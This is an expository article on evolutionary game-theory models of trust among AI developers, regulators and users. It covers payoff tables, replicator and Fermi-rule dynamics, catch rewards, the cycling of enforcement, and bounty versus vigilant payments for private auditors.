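# Evolutionary models of trust among AI developers, regulators and users

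## The three players, their payoffs and the method of analysis

Evolutionary models of trust in AI governance describe mathematically how firms that build artificial intelligence, bodies that enforce safety rules on those firms, and the people and companies that use the products affect one another. A developer (some papers write "creator") chooses whether to build its AI safely or unsafely. A regulator, either a public body or a private auditor, chooses whether to enforce the rules or be lax. A user chooses whether to adopt an AI system. The models use evolutionary game theory, which treats each group as a population whose members copy whichever behaviour gives their peers the highest payoff, and works out how common each behaviour becomes. Biologists devised the theory to study animal behaviour. Researchers have since applied it to decisions about climate change and nuclear war, according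 to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Users usually cannot see whether an AI system is safe. In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) gave the example of a virtual sales agent on a shop's website that recommends one product over another. The customer cannot tell whether that product is better or whether the shop has a deal with its manufacturer. To find out, the customer would need to know about the agent's source code, the rival products and the shop's business relations.

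Safe development costs more than unsafe development, so a developer whose customers cannot tell the difference saves money by cutting safety. A regulator could check for them, but this can mean auditing source code, training data and training runs, and a regulator saves money by skipping that work. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) noted in *Trust AI Regulation?*, the preprint that began this line of work, that the problem can arise when governments delegate enforcement to private audit firms, which have their own profits to protect. Researchers use the models to study when safe development, enforcement and adoption can nevertheless sustain one another. The question is still partly open, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* calls for future research on when users' trust and adoption slow down or speed up risky AI races.

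### Where the models came from

One forerunner was an evolutionary model of an AI race that had developers in it but no users, and no regulators who made choices. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues modelled a race between two development teams for a large final prize, with smaller earnings in each round along the way. A safe team pays a safety cost and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a higher speed $s$, but runs a risk $p_r$ of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. (Some teams in the model start out safe and then copy their rival's last move; leaving them out gave similar results.)

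When the prize is close, everyone does better if all teams are safe, provided that $p_r > 1 - 1/s$. Copying leads the teams to safety only if $p_r > 1 - 1/(3s)$. If an unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one ($s = 1.5$), the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues called the range between them the dilemma zone, where safety would be better for all but unsafe development spreads anyway. Below 33%, the teams gain collectively by taking the risk, and rules against it would do harm. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) started from the same zone.

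The race model represents regulation only as a fixed probability of detecting unsafe work, and nobody in the model decides whether to look for it. This omission matters if regulators have interests of their own, a central point of *The stuff we swim in* (Powers, Linnyk and colleagues, 2023), which argues that regulation alone will not lead to justifiable trust in AI. The article describes the standard view of AI governance as a triangle of regulator, developer and AI system, in which users trust the system because they trust the developer and the regulator behind it.

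Powers and colleagues granted that regulation works in settings that change slowly, and cited periodic vehicle inspections. But they objected that the triangle ignores regulators' and developers' own goals, which may not benefit the user. They added that legislation lags behind technology. In the CumEx tax scandal, for instance, regulators could detect the loopholes only once people were already exploiting them. Rules that come late also tend to go too far, which favours the large firms that can afford to stay ahead. They proposed public education and a stronger role for academics and the media as independent commentators. Their argument is verbal and does not establish how large a fine, or how cheap an inspection, would be enough.

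Alalawi and colleagues set out to answer questions of that kind with a model in which regulators have costs and income of their own and users form a third population. Encarnação, Santos and colleagues (2016) had already used three populations in *Paradigm shifts and the interplay between state, business and civil sectors*, which modelled the public, private and civil sectors as an evolutionary game. The eleven authors included Powers and Han, as well as Bova and Di Stefano, who had studied incentives for AI regulators with other colleagues in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). The work came out of a workshop on modelling AI governance funded by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. *Applied Mathematics and Computation* published the final version, *Trust AI regulation?* (2026), online in July 2025, in volume 508, dated January 2026.

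### The payoff table

In each encounter, one user meets one developer and one regulator, all picked at random from their populations. Eight parameters determine each player's payoff. The values on the right are those Alalawi and colleagues used for most of their calculations.

| Symbol | Meaning | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| $b_U$ | what a user gains from adopting safe AI | 4 |
| $\varepsilon$ | risk factor: the fraction of $b_U$ that a user gets from unsafe AI; at most 1, and below zero if unsafe AI does net harm | varies |
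| $b_P$ | what a developer earns when a user adopts | 4 |
| $c_P$ | safety cost: the extra cost of building safely | 0.5 |
| $u$ | fine: what an unsafe developer loses when the regulator enforces | 1.5 |
| $b_R$ | adoption income: what a regulator earns when a user adopts | 4 |
| $c_R$ | enforcement cost | 0.5 |
| $v$ | sanction cost: what imposing the fine costs the regulator | 0.5 |

Each of the three players has two choices, which makes eight combinations. The papers label each combination with three letters, in the order user, developer, regulator. The first letter is T (trust) or N (no trust), and each of the other two is C (cooperate) or D (defect).

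| User | Developer | Regulator | Label | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adopts | safe | enforces | TCC | $b_U = 4$ | $b_P - c_P = 3.5$ | $b_R - c_R = 3.5$ |
| adopts | safe | lax | TCD | $b_U = 4$ | $b_P - c_P = 3.5$ | $b_R = 4$ |
| adopts | unsafe | enforces | TDC | $\varepsilon b_U = 4\varepsilon$ | $b_P - u = 2.5$ | $b_R - c_R - v = 3$ |
| adopts | unsafe | lax | TDD | $\varepsilon b_U = 4\varepsilon$ | $b_P = 4$ | $b_R = 4$ |
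| declines | safe | enforces | NCC | 0 | $-c_P = -0.5$ | $-c_R = -0.5$ |
| declines | safe | lax | NCD | 0 | $-c_P = -0.5$ | 0 |
| declines | unsafe | enforces | NDC | 0 | 0 | $-c_R = -0.5$ |
| declines | unsafe | lax | NDD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row, TCC, is the full-cooperation state, and the bottom row, NDD, is the no-adoption state.

In one possible encounter, the user adopts, the developer has built unsafely and the regulator enforces. The developer earns 4 from the sale and loses 1.5 to the fine, which leaves 2.5. The regulator earns 4, spends 0.5 on enforcement and another 0.5 on imposing the fine, and keeps 3. The user gets $4\varepsilon$, which is 2 if unsafe AI still delivers half the normal benefit ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) and −2 if it does harm on balance (for example, $\varepsilon = -0.5$).

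The payoffs would have been different if one player had changed its choice while the other two kept theirs. If the developer had built safely, it would have received 3.5 instead of 2.5, because the fine is larger than the safety cost. If the regulator had been lax, it would have received 4 instead of 3, and the developer would also have received 4. If the user had declined, the user and the developer would both have received 0, and the regulator would have lost 0.5.

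Under the payoffs in the table, enforcement makes unsafe development less profitable, but it neither keeps unsafe AI from the user nor compensates the user for it. A developer pays the safety cost whether or not anyone adopts, while the fine applies only when someone does. The regulator's income depends only on adoption, so in this basic game the regulator never earns back what it spends on enforcement. Alalawi and colleagues therefore added a catch reward ($b_{fo}$), a payment to regulators for catching unsafe developers, and in another version let users look at the regulator's record.

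A developer's payoff in the table depends only on the user and the regulator, whereas in the race model a team's earnings fell when its opponent cut corners. Developers compete here only in the sense that they copy their more successful peers, and Alalawi and colleagues acknowledged that they do not fully capture the race between AI companies. The usual values are illustrative, not drawn from firms' accounts or regulators' budgets. Their order matters more than their exact size (the fine exceeds the safety cost, for example), so the results are best read as showing which orderings lead to which outcomes.

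### Copying in very large populations

Classical game theory assumes that players reason their way to the best choice, while evolutionary game theory assumes only that they notice who is doing better and sometimes copy them. This assumption is plausible for users and for private auditors who compete for business, but less plausible for a national regulator, which has few peers to imitate.

Let $x$ be the fraction of users who adopt, $y$ the fraction of developers who build safely and $z$ the fraction of regulators who enforce. Building safely always costs a developer $c_P$, but it avoids the fine $u$ only when the user adopts and the regulator enforces, which happens with probability $xz$. The average advantage of safe over unsafe development is therefore $uxz - c_P$. With the usual values $u = 1.5$ and $c_P = 0.5$, this is $1.5xz - 0.5$, which is positive when $xz$ exceeds one third.

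Replicator dynamics turn this advantage into a rate of change. For developers the equation is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)\,(f_{\text{safe}} - f_{\text{unsafe}}),$$

where $f$ stands for the average payoff of each strategy. The factor $y(1-y)$ is there because copying needs both a member who already behaves in the new way and another who does not yet. Users and regulators follow equations of the same form, and the three are linked, since each group's payoffs depend on what the others are doing. Suppose 60% of users adopt and half of the regulators enforce. Then $xz = 0.3$, safe development earns 0.05 less than unsafe development, and safe developers slowly disappear. If 70% of regulators enforce, $xz$ rises to 0.42, the advantage becomes +0.13 and safe development spreads. Later models give users more than two options, and there the rule is that a strategy grows whenever it earns more than the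 average in its own population.

The possible values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ fill a cube, and its eight corners are the eight rows of the payoff table, with every member of each population making the same choice. Nothing moves at a corner, because there is nobody different to copy. What matters is whether the populations return there after a few members try something else. A corner that passes this test is a stable state. The test is simple: change one player's choice, leave the other two alone, and see whether that player gains. If no single change pays, the corner is stable. (Formally, one computes the eigenvalues of the Jacobian matrix at the corner, and these turn out to be exactly the three gains from switching. All three must be negative.)

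At the no-adoption state with $\varepsilon = -0.5$, a user who adopts gets −2 instead of 0, and a developer who switches to safe development or a regulator who starts to enforce gets −0.5 instead of 0. Nobody gains by switching, so the state is stable. The full-cooperation state is unstable because a regulator there gains 0.5 by becoming lax.

A corner that passes the test is locally stable, which means that the populations return to it after a small disturbance. They may not reach it from a distant starting point, and they may circle indefinitely without settling at any corner.

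### Copying subject to chance

Real populations are finite, and people sometimes copy the wrong example. Most papers in this literature therefore run a second analysis, in which each population typically has 100 members and copying is a matter of probability. One member, A, compares payoffs with a randomly chosen peer, B, and adopts B's strategy with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(f_B - f_A)}}.$$

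This is the Fermi rule, which Traulsen and Nowak, in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, borrowed from statistical mechanics. The parameter $\beta$, the strength of selection, sets how closely copying follows payoffs. When $\beta$ is zero, A copies with a probability of one half, whatever the payoffs. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the rule approaches best response, according to *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020). Alalawi and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, which is weak selection. At that value, an enforcing regulator with a payoff of 3.5 that compares itself with a lax one with a payoff of 4 has about a 51% chance of copying it. With $\beta = 10$, the chance would be above 99%.

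Such a slight tilt still adds up over many rounds of copying. The fixation probability measures by how much: it is the chance that a single member with a new strategy ends up being copied by its whole population. In these games the payoff gap $\Delta$ between two strategies does not change as one of them spreads, because members of a population never play against each other, a property of such games that Veller and Hayward (2015), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, put to use. For a population of $Z$ members the formula is then short:

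$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + q + q^2 + \dots + q^{Z-1}}, \qquad q = e^{-\beta\Delta}.$$

With no payoff gap, $q$ is 1 and a newcomer has a one in 100 chance of taking over the population. In the full-cooperation state, a single lax regulator among 99 enforcing ones has a payoff advantage of 0.5, and its chance is about 4.9%. A lone enforcer among lax regulators, with the same gap against it, has a chance of about 0.035%. A switch from enforcing to lax regulation is therefore about 140 times likelier than the reverse, even though the probability of each act of copying is close to 50%.

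The last step assumes that members only rarely experiment with a new strategy at random. Each experiment then succeeds or dies out before the next one begins, and the populations spend nearly all their time at the eight corners. Veller and Hayward proved that this simplification holds when experiments are rare enough. The fixation probabilities, each divided by three because the experiment may occur in any of the three populations, give the chance $\Lambda_{ij}$ of moving from corner $i$ to corner $j$. The stationary distribution is the set of long-run time shares $s_j$ that these moves leave unchanged:

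$$s_j = \sum_i s_i \Lambda_{ij}.$$

If the full-cooperation state has a share of 0.4, the populations spend 40% of their time there in the long run, wherever they started. This share measures something different from stability. A corner that fails the stability test can still have a sizeable share if the populations keep passing through it, and a stable corner can have a share below 1. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defended the method on the ground that it accounts for findings from behavioural experiments with people. That gives some support for applying it to users, but weaker support for applying it to firms and public agencies.

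### Three meanings of trust

The meaning of "trust" varies from paper to paper. In the basic game, users trust a system if they adopt it, whatever the regulator or developer has done. This trust is unconditional, and it is weak evidence of what they believe. For example, when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, a user who knows the system is unsafe still gains 2 by adopting it, and so counts as trusting.

Alalawi and colleagues also gave users the option of adopting only when they know that the regulator enforces the rules. This strategy is called conditional trust, and users who follow it are called discerning users. They judge the regulator by its record, which the model assumes is public, rather than judging the product itself. If the regulator is lax, discerning users don't adopt, so they miss the benefit of the product even when the developer has built it safely.

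The remaining meaning of trust, which is older than the three-player models, is checking a partner's behaviour less often. Han, Perret and Powers began from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea that trust is a willingness to take risks under uncertainty, which spares people the effort of thinking every interaction through. They studied repeated games in which checking what the other player did lowers a player's payoff. A trusting player checks every time at first, then only occasionally once the partner has behaved well often enough.

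Perret and colleagues argued for this definition over the alternatives. Equating trust with cooperative acts such as adoption, they wrote, confuses a result with one of its causes, which makes it impossible to ask whether trust promotes cooperation. Psychological definitions, such as regarding the other party as benevolent and honest, refer to inner states that an observer may be unable to read in people or language models, whereas checking can be observed. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the definition to users and AI developers, and represented the regulator only as a fixed penalty. In their main calculations, a trusting user checks every round until the developer has been safe three times in a row, then checks in one round out of four.

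Whether a user counts as trusting an AI system can depend on the definition. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and verifies each answer trusts it completely in the basic game and not at all in the model of Bashir and colleagues. Trust as one paper defines it can therefore rise while trust as another defines it falls. A survey of how honest or competent people believe an AI system to be would measure something that none of the three definitions directly captures.

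## Mathematical analysis: regulators without and with a reward for enforcing

### Why enforcement dies out in the basic game

The payoff table gives the average gain from switching for each of the three populations. With a share $y$ of safe developers, the average advantage of adopting over declining is

$$b_U\,[\,y + \varepsilon(1-y)\,].$$

Safe development has the advantage $uxz - c_P$, as before. A regulator that enforces always pays the enforcement cost. It also pays the sanction cost when a user has adopted the product of an unsafe developer, which happens with probability $x(1-y)$. The advantage of enforcing over being lax is therefore

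$$-c_R - x(1-y)\,v,$$

which is negative whatever users and developers do. With the usual values it lies between −0.5 and −1.

The expression contains neither the adoption income $b_R$, which a lax regulator earns too, nor the fine, which costs the developer money without paying the regulator anything. (Conditional trust, the other remedy that Alalawi and colleagues studied, works by making the adoption income depend on enforcement.)

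Under replicator dynamics, the number of enforcing regulators per lax one, $z/(1-z)$, shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-c_R t}$, where $c_R$ is the cost of enforcement. If $c_R = 0.5$, this ratio halves at least once every 1.4 units of time, though these units don't correspond to a fixed number of months or years.

A larger fine delays the decline of safe developers but does not prevent it. Suppose that all users adopt and that half of the regulators enforce at the start. Once the enforcing share falls below $c_P/u$, unsafe development has the higher payoff. With a fine of 1.5, this threshold is one third, and enforcement drops below it within 1.4 units of time. With a fine of 15, the threshold is one thirtieth, and the drop takes up to 6.7 units. With a fine of 150, it takes up to 11.4. Multiplying the fine by 100 therefore delays the decline by about ten units of time.

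Users' final behaviour depends on the risk factor $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is above zero, adopting pays even when every developer is unsafe, so all users adopt unsafe AI under lax regulators (TDD). With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, users then get 2 instead of the 4 they would get under full cooperation. Developers and regulators get 4 each instead of 3.5, so they have no reason to return to full cooperation. If $\varepsilon$ is below zero, adopting pays only while the share of safe developers exceeds $-\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is one third when $\varepsilon = -0.5$. Once the share falls below that level, users stop adopting, and the populations end in the no-adoption state.

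A law that obliged every regulator to enforce would change this, but it would not be enough by itself for harmful AI. With $z = 1$ and $\varepsilon = -0.5$, developers do better by being safe if more than a third of users adopt, and users do better by adopting if more than a third of developers are safe. If both shares start above one third, they rise to 100%, but if both start below it, they fall to zero even though every regulator enforces.

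The point where both shares equal one third is a saddle, a tipping point that populations move away from. *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (Song, Duong and Han, 2026) considers two populations with two strategies each, whose members earn payoffs only from meeting the other population. It proves that a mixed equilibrium in such a game never attracts the populations, because it is either a saddle or a centre, a point that they circle without coming closer. The result applies here because, when all regulators enforce, only users and developers are left to change.

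### Paying regulators for what they catch

The catch reward $b_{fo}$ changes a single entry in the payoff table: what a regulator gets for enforcing when a user has adopted an unsafe developer's product (TDC). With a reward of 2, that payoff rises from 3 to 5, while a lax regulator in the same position gets 4. The average advantage of enforcing becomes

$$-c_R + x(1-y)\,m, \qquad m = b_{fo} - v,$$

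where $m$ is the net catch reward, the payment minus the cost of imposing the fine. With $b_{fo} = 2$ and $v = 0.5$ it is 1.5. If $m$ is smaller than the enforcement cost, enforcing never pays and the basic game's result stands.

A bigger reward can restore enforcement, but it cannot make any corner with safe development stable. In the full-cooperation state (TCC), there are no unsafe developers to catch, so a regulator still gains by becoming lax. If regulators are lax and users adopt (TCD), a developer saves the safety cost by turning unsafe. If users decline (NCC and NCD), the fine never applies, so a developer again saves the safety cost by turning unsafe. All three arguments hold regardless of the size of the reward, the fine or the risk factor.

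The 2024 preprint nevertheless listed TCD as stable when unsafe AI does net harm and the fine exceeds the safety cost. TCD is not stable under these conditions, because a safe developer would raise its payoff from 3.5 to 4 by turning unsafe, and no regulator would fine it.

The possible outcomes in very large populations are as follows.

| Risk factor | Reward and fine | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
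| $\varepsilon > 0$ | $m < c_R$ | everyone adopts unsafe AI, regulators are lax (TDD) |
| $\varepsilon > 0$ | $m > c_R$, $u < c_P$ | everyone adopts unsafe AI, regulators enforce (TDC) |
| $\varepsilon > 0$ | $m > c_R$, $u > c_P$ | everyone adopts, while safety and enforcement rise and fall in turn |
| $\varepsilon < 0$ | $m < c_R(1-\varepsilon)$ or $u < c_P$ | no adoption (NDD) |
| $\varepsilon < 0$ | $m > c_R(1-\varepsilon)$, $u > c_P$ | the same rise and fall with full adoption, or no adoption, depending on the start |

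In the second row, developers build unsafely and pay the fine because this costs them less than building safely, and regulators rely on the rewards they get for catching them.

### The cycle of enforcement and neglect

Suppose every user adopts, the net catch reward is 1.5, and the other parameters have their usual values. If almost all developers are unsafe and almost all regulators are lax at first, a regulator that starts to enforce earns 5 while its lax peers earn 4, so others copy it. An unsafe developer's average payoff is $4 - 1.5z$, where $z$ is the fraction of regulators that enforce. Once $z$ exceeds one third, this payoff falls below the safe developer's 3.5, and safe development spreads.

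This success reduces the regulators' income. An enforcing regulator earns 1.5 for each unsafe developer it meets, so once fewer than a third of developers are unsafe, its average reward falls below the 0.5 that enforcement costs. Regulators then become lax. Once fewer than a third of them enforce, developers again earn more by cutting corners, and unsafe developers multiply until enforcing is profitable again.

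The averages over a full cycle follow from a short argument. After one round, the number of safe developers per unsafe one is back at its starting value. This ratio grows at a rate equal to the payoff advantage of safe development, $uz - c_P$, so the advantage must average exactly zero over the cycle. The same holds for regulators and their advantage, $m(1-y) - c_R$. With bars for averages over time,

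$$\bar z = \frac{c_P}{u} = \frac{0.5}{1.5} = \frac13, \qquad \bar y = 1 - \frac{c_R}{b_{fo} - v} = 1 - \frac{0.5}{1.5} = \frac23.$$

So, on average, two thirds of developers are safe and one third of regulators enforce. Alalawi and colleagues wrote that the reward leads to "some level" of safe development and trust. In a very large population with these values, that level is two thirds.

The size of the swings around these averages depends on where the populations start. With these parameter values, the quantity $y^2(1-y)\,z(1-z)^2$ is constant along each path, so each path is a closed loop. If half of the developers are safe and half of the regulators enforce at the start, the share of safe developers moves between about 43% and 86%, and the share of enforcing regulators between about 14% and 57%. If both shares start at 10%, the share of safe developers moves between about 7% and 99.5%.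 The average share of safe developers is two thirds in both cases, but in the second case users go through long periods when almost no safe products are available.

The equations give a family of nested closed loops, none of which attracts its neighbours. This is the centre that Song and colleagues described. The preprint called the pattern a stable limit cycle, which would mean a single loop that draws in the paths around it. The difference matters in practice because a shock to the populations, such as a scandal that makes many developers switch to safe behaviour at once, moves them to another loop, and nothing brings them back to the old one.

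The cycle may persist because the model has no competition within a population. Song and colleagues also drew random payoffs for two-population games in which members interact within their own population as well. A mixed equilibrium in such a game had a one-in-four chance of attracting nearby populations. Adding competition between developers could therefore make the swings shrink over time, but it could also make them grow.

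### Fines and the inspection game

When all users adopt, developers and regulators play a version of the inspection game. In this standard model, one party decides whether to break a rule, and an inspector decides whether to pay for a check. Neither has a choice that is always best. If the inspector always checks, the other party complies and checking is a waste of money, but if the inspector never checks, the other party breaks the rule and checking becomes worthwhile.

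Classical game theory solves this with a mixed equilibrium, in which each party chooses at random with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. The probability of a violation must be just high enough for the inspector's expected reward to cover the cost of a check. It therefore depends on the inspector's costs and rewards, not on the violator's penalty, which determines how often the inspector checks. For the values above, the equilibrium is two thirds compliance and one third inspection, the same as the averages of the evolutionary cycle. In the evolutionary version, populations of imitators would circle this point rather than settle on it.

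Doubling the fine from 1.5 to 3 thus halves average enforcement, from one third to one sixth, and leaves average safety at two thirds. Developers face the same expected fine because regulators check half as often. To raise safety, a government would have to change the regulators' payoffs. Cutting the enforcement cost from 0.5 to 0.25 raises average safety to 83%, and raising the net catch reward from 1.5 to 5 raises it to 90%.

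A larger fine could even reduce safety. If firms contested it harder in court, the sanction cost might rise from 0.5 to 1 while the catch reward stayed at 2. The net reward would then drop to 1, and average safety would fall from 67% to 50%.

All this assumes that regulators enforce only as much as benefits them. If a statute or a ring-fenced budget held enforcement at 20% of encounters and every user adopted AI, any fine above 2.5 would make safe development the better choice, and all developers would eventually choose it. Whether heavier fines make AI safer therefore depends a good deal on how free regulators are to reduce their effort when developers develop safely. A public agency with a legal duty to inspect is less free to do so than a private auditor paid by results.

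### When unsafe AI does net harm

So far every user adopted. That is where users end up when $\varepsilon$ is above zero, but when unsafe AI does net harm they may leave during the part of the cycle in which most developers are unsafe. Adopting pays as long as the unsafe share of developers is below $1/(1-\varepsilon)$. Averaged over the cycle, the unsafe share is $c_R/m$. Because the users' advantage changes in proportion to this share, the average decides whether a few users who decline will gain followers or lose them. Trust survives the cycle if $c_R/m < 1/(1-\varepsilon)$, or

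$$b_{fo} - v > c_R\,(1-\varepsilon).$$

With $\varepsilon = -0.5$ and an enforcement cost of 0.5, the net catch reward must exceed 0.75. The reward of 1.5 used above is enough for any $\varepsilon$ above −2, where unsafe AI costs its user 8, twice what safe AI brings. Alalawi and colleagues limited their claim for the reward to technology that is not too risky, and for very large populations this inequality says how risky that is. (In their calculations for small populations subject to chance, the reward failed to bring about adoption at all when $\varepsilon$ was below zero.)

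Even a generous reward leaves the no-adoption state stable. When nobody adopts, regulators have no unsafe products in use to catch, so they earn no reward. With $m = 1.5$, a regulator loses money by enforcing whenever fewer than a third of users adopt, even if every developer is unsafe. Two societies with the same rules, fines and rewards can therefore end up with different outcomes: widespread use with recurring lapses in safety, or no use at all. In some of the preprint's numerical runs with this reward, users came to trust fully. In others, they never adopted and regulators stopped enforcing.

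For $\varepsilon = -0.5$ and the other values as before, an equilibrium between these outcomes lies where half of users adopt, a third of developers are safe and two thirds of regulators enforce. In general its coordinates are

$$x^* = \frac{c_R(1-\varepsilon)}{b_{fo}-v}, \qquad y^* = \frac{-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad z^* = \frac{c_P\,(b_{fo}-v)}{u\,c_R\,(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

This equilibrium is unstable. Populations close to it drift away, towards full adoption on one side and no adoption on the other. The preprint's formula for $z^*$ left out $c_R$, and would put enforcement at one third in this example. At that level, safe development would earn 0.25 less than unsafe development and would decline, so it cannot be an equilibrium.

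For harmful AI, raising the net reward from 1.5 to 2 lowers $x^*$ from 50% to 37.5%, so the populations can tip towards adoption from a smaller base of users. But once the public has given up on a technology, a government cannot bring it back with a catch reward, however large.

### Bounties and vigilant payments for private regulators

A catch reward pays regulators for finding violations but not for preventing them. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied this weakness and compared the reward with a different kind of payment. They modelled a regulatory market, a proposed system in which governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator to show that they meet the targets.

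The model has two populations, regulators and AI companies. It has no users, and the government sets the payments from outside. Companies race in pairs, as in the race model by Han and colleagues. A regulator chooses between high and low quality. A high-quality regulator invests in tools and staff and catches an unsafe company with probability $p_h$. A low-quality regulator saves the money and catches an unsafe company with probability $p_l$, which Bova and colleagues set to zero. A regulator that catches a company forces it to slow down to a fraction of the safe speed.

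Companies see the regulator's quality before they act, which strongly affects the results. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only if its regulator is of high quality.

Without government money, a low-quality regulator breaks even ($r_l = 0$) and a high-quality one loses 1 ($r_h = -1$). The government has a budget $g$ for each company regulated, but it cannot see a regulator's quality, so a flat subsidy would change nothing. Bova and colleagues therefore considered two conditional payments. A bounty incentive pays $g$ only for catching an unsafe company. A vigilant incentive always pays $g$, but the government takes the money back if the regulator missed unsafe behaviour that it should have detected. With $g = 1.2$ and $p_h = 0.6$, the regulators' payoffs are these:

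| Companies are | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always safe | $r_h = -1$ | $r_l = 0$ | $r_h + g = 0.2$ | $r_l + g = 1.2$ |
| always unsafe | $r_h + gp_h = -0.28$ | $r_l + gp_l = 0$ | $r_h + gp_h^2 = -0.57$ | $r_l + gp_l^2 = 0$ |
| safe only under high quality | $r_h = -1$ | $r_l + gp_l = 0$ | $r_h + g = 0.2$ | $r_l + gp_l^2 = 0$ |

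(The detection rate is squared under the vigilant incentive, presumably because two companies race and the regulator has to catch both to keep its payment.)

The last row decides the matter. When companies adjust to what they see, a high-quality regulator never meets an unsafe company, so it collects no bounty and bears the full cost of its investment. Under the vigilant incentive it keeps its payment, and the low-quality regulator loses it. High quality then pays if $r_h + g > r_l + gp_l^2$, or

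$$g > \frac{r_l - r_h}{1 - p_l^2}.$$

With the values above, $g$ must exceed 1, the difference in profit between the two kinds of regulator.

Bova and colleagues then let 50 regulators and 50 companies copy one another, subject to chance. They looked closely at a case in the dilemma zone where the disaster risk was 60% and unsafe companies were 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Under bounties, regulators learned to skip the investment, and companies behaved as if there were no regulators. Under vigilant payments, many regulators chose high quality in the dilemma zone, and unsafe behaviour became rarer.

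Setting $g = 1.2$ somewhat disadvantages bounties in this comparison, because a high-quality regulator loses money even when every company is unsafe. The bounty would have to exceed $1/0.6$, about 1.67, for the regulator to profit in that case. However, the argument from the last row holds for a bounty of any size. Bova and colleagues compared the likely result to credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–8, with established regulators giving a false impression of safety while new risks go unnoticed.

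Vigilant payments did not remove complacency altogether. If all regulators are of high quality, a company that is always safe does exactly as well as one that adjusts, so companies can drift into being always safe. A low-quality regulator then earns 1.2, while a high-quality one earns 0.2, so regulators cut their investment and unsafe companies eventually reappear.

At $g = 1.2$, a high-quality regulator loses out when companies are always unsafe, which slows the move towards safety. A payment above about 2.8 would reverse this, but regulators would then also invest in cases where the risk is so low that everyone gains from going fast, which Bova and colleagues called overregulation. For the same reason, they found that the best detection rate in their setting was around 60%.

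The payoffs also explain why bounties do so much worse here than the catch reward does in the three-player model, where it sustained two thirds safety on average. If that model used a vigilant payment instead, a lax regulator would lose $g$ exactly when an enforcing one would have earned a catch reward. The difference in payoff between enforcing and being lax would be the same, so the populations would cycle just as before. The two payments differ in the model of Bova and colleagues because companies see the regulator's quality and respond at once. In the three-player model, developers change only by copying one another, and while they are slow to react, regulators can keep earning rewards by catching violations. The case for bounties therefore weakens as AI firms become better informed about the regulators they face.

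Vigilant payments rely on the government finding out about every failure its regulators missed. If it found out about only half, a low-quality regulator facing companies that adjust would keep its payment half the time, and $g$ would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. Bova and colleagues acknowledged that the scheme needs a government with strong monitoring of its own. This partly weakens the reason for hiring private regulators, although noticing a failure after the fact may be easier than detecting it in an audit.

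The journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), uses the term "auditors" instead of "regulators" and "Adversarial Incentives" instead of "bounties". It also reports that, in concentrated markets, results were the same with around 10 auditors, but the benefits of paying auditors were weaker with around 10 AI companies. This is a limitation for the most advanced AI systems, which only a handful of companies build.

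Neither version includes users, so the model cannot show whether vigilant payments would lead anyone to trust AI, or whether losing users would punish unsafe companies sooner than the regulators do.

### Rewards and penalties in a model of AI misinformation

*Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) again includes users, and in its model the full-cooperation state can be stable. The players are AI firms that generate true or false information, users who adopt or ignore it, and a government that regulates or does not. The model uses the same replicator dynamics with different payoffs.

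A firm pays $C_1$ to produce true information and earns a market return $R_1$ if users adopt it. If users adopt false information, the firm earns nothing and loses $L_1$ in reputation. A government that regulates pays truthful firms a reward $F$ and fines the others $\alpha F$. Users gain $V_1$ from true information and lose $V_2$ from false information. They pay $C_2$ to adopt either kind and lose $L_2$ if they adopt neither. Regulating costs the government $C_3$ and earns it $B_g$, plus $R_2$ if users adopt true information. A government that does not regulate loses $D_g$.

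If $x$, $y$ and $z$ again stand for the shares of adopting users, truthful firms and regulating governments, the three advantages are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{adopting:} &\quad y(V_1+V_2) - V_2 - C_2 + L_2,\\
\text{telling the truth:} &\quad x(R_1+L_1) + zF(1+\alpha) - C_1,\\
\text{regulating:} &\quad xyR_2 + B_g + D_g - C_3.
\end{aligned}$$

Seven of the eight corners can be stable. The exception is the corner with truthful firms, no adoption and no regulation, because a firm there would be wasting $C_1$.

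| Firms | Users | Government | Stable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | ignore | does not regulate | $V_2+C_2>L_2$; $B_g+D_g<C_3$ |
| false | ignore | regulates | $F(1+\alpha)<C_1$; $V_2+C_2>L_2$; $B_g+D_g>C_3$ |
| false | adopt | does not regulate | $R_1+L_1<C_1$; $V_2+C_2<L_2$; $B_g+D_g<C_3$ |
| false | adopt | regulates | $F(1+\alpha)+R_1+L_1<C_1$; $V_2+C_2<L_2$; $B_g+D_g>C_3$ |
| true | ignore | regulates | $F(1+\alpha)>C_1$; $V_1+L_2<C_2$; $B_g+D_g>C_3$ |
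| true | adopt | does not regulate | $R_1+L_1>C_1$; $V_1+L_2>C_2$; $B_g+D_g+R_2<C_3$ |
| true | adopt | regulates | $F(1+\alpha)+R_1+L_1>C_1$; $V_1+L_2>C_2$; $B_g+D_g+R_2>C_3$ |

(Li and colleagues included $R_2$ in the second row's condition, but by their own equations the government earns $R_2$ only when users adopt true information.)

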